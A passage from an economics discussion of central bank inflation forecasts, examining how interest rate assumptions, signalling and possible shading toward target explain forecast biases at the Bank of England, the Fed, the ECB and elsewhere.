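A forecast based on market rates can also show the public what the committee thinks of those rates. In late 2022 the Bank of England's most likely forecast for inflation two years ahead, at market rates, was 1.4%. Since the target was 2%, readers could infer that the committee expected to raise rates less than markets had priced in. If markets responded to this signal and interest rates stayed lower, inflation would tend to exceed 1.4%, and a researcher would record a forecast error even though the signal had worked. The signal was ambiguous, though, because the Bank's mean forecast, which allowed for upward risks, was 1.9%.

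Faust and Leeper, in *Forecasts and Inflation Reports*, show that outsiders can seldom work out a central bank's real expectations from forecasts based on assumed interest rates. They recommend that banks first publish the interest rate path they expect, then the inflation and output forecasts that go with it, and only then forecasts for other interest rate paths. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld doubt that this would give banks much more influence over expectations, because people would learn that forecasts based on the bank's own expected path were no more accurate than the others.

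Goodhart and Pradhan reject the idea that central banks steer public expectations by publishing forecasts they don't believe. They argue that hundreds of experts in several countries worked on these forecasts over decades, so any deception would have leaked and ruined the bank's reputation. Goodhart also saw no conscious deception while on the committee. These are good arguments against organised deception, but they don't rule out many small judgements that each move a forecast slightly towards the target.

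### Biases that feedback cannot explain

Policy affects inflation too slowly to explain forecast failures at the shortest horizons. Greenbook forecasts for the current quarter failed Faust and Wright's test, and Capistrán found that staff over-predicted current-quarter inflation after 1979. Staff knew the interest rate for most of that quarter, and any change in it would have had almost no effect on prices before the quarter ended.

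Feedback also does not explain biases up to a year ahead well, including those at the ECB and the Bank of Korea. If a quarter of policy's eventual effect arrived within four quarters, the uncertainty about the response in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model would also be a quarter as large, with a standard deviation of 0.075 instead of 0.3. Staff would then shade the forecast by only 0.6% of the gap from target, or about 0.01 points when the gap is 2 points. Granziera and colleagues found that the ECB's bias at this horizon was nearly 0.4 points when inflation was high, and errors in the assumed interest rate did not explain it.

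Private forecasters made errors similar to the Fed's in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and to the Bank of England's after 2021. They can use whatever interest rate they expect and have no committee to influence, so neither an assumed rate nor an attempt to soften the policy response would explain their errors.
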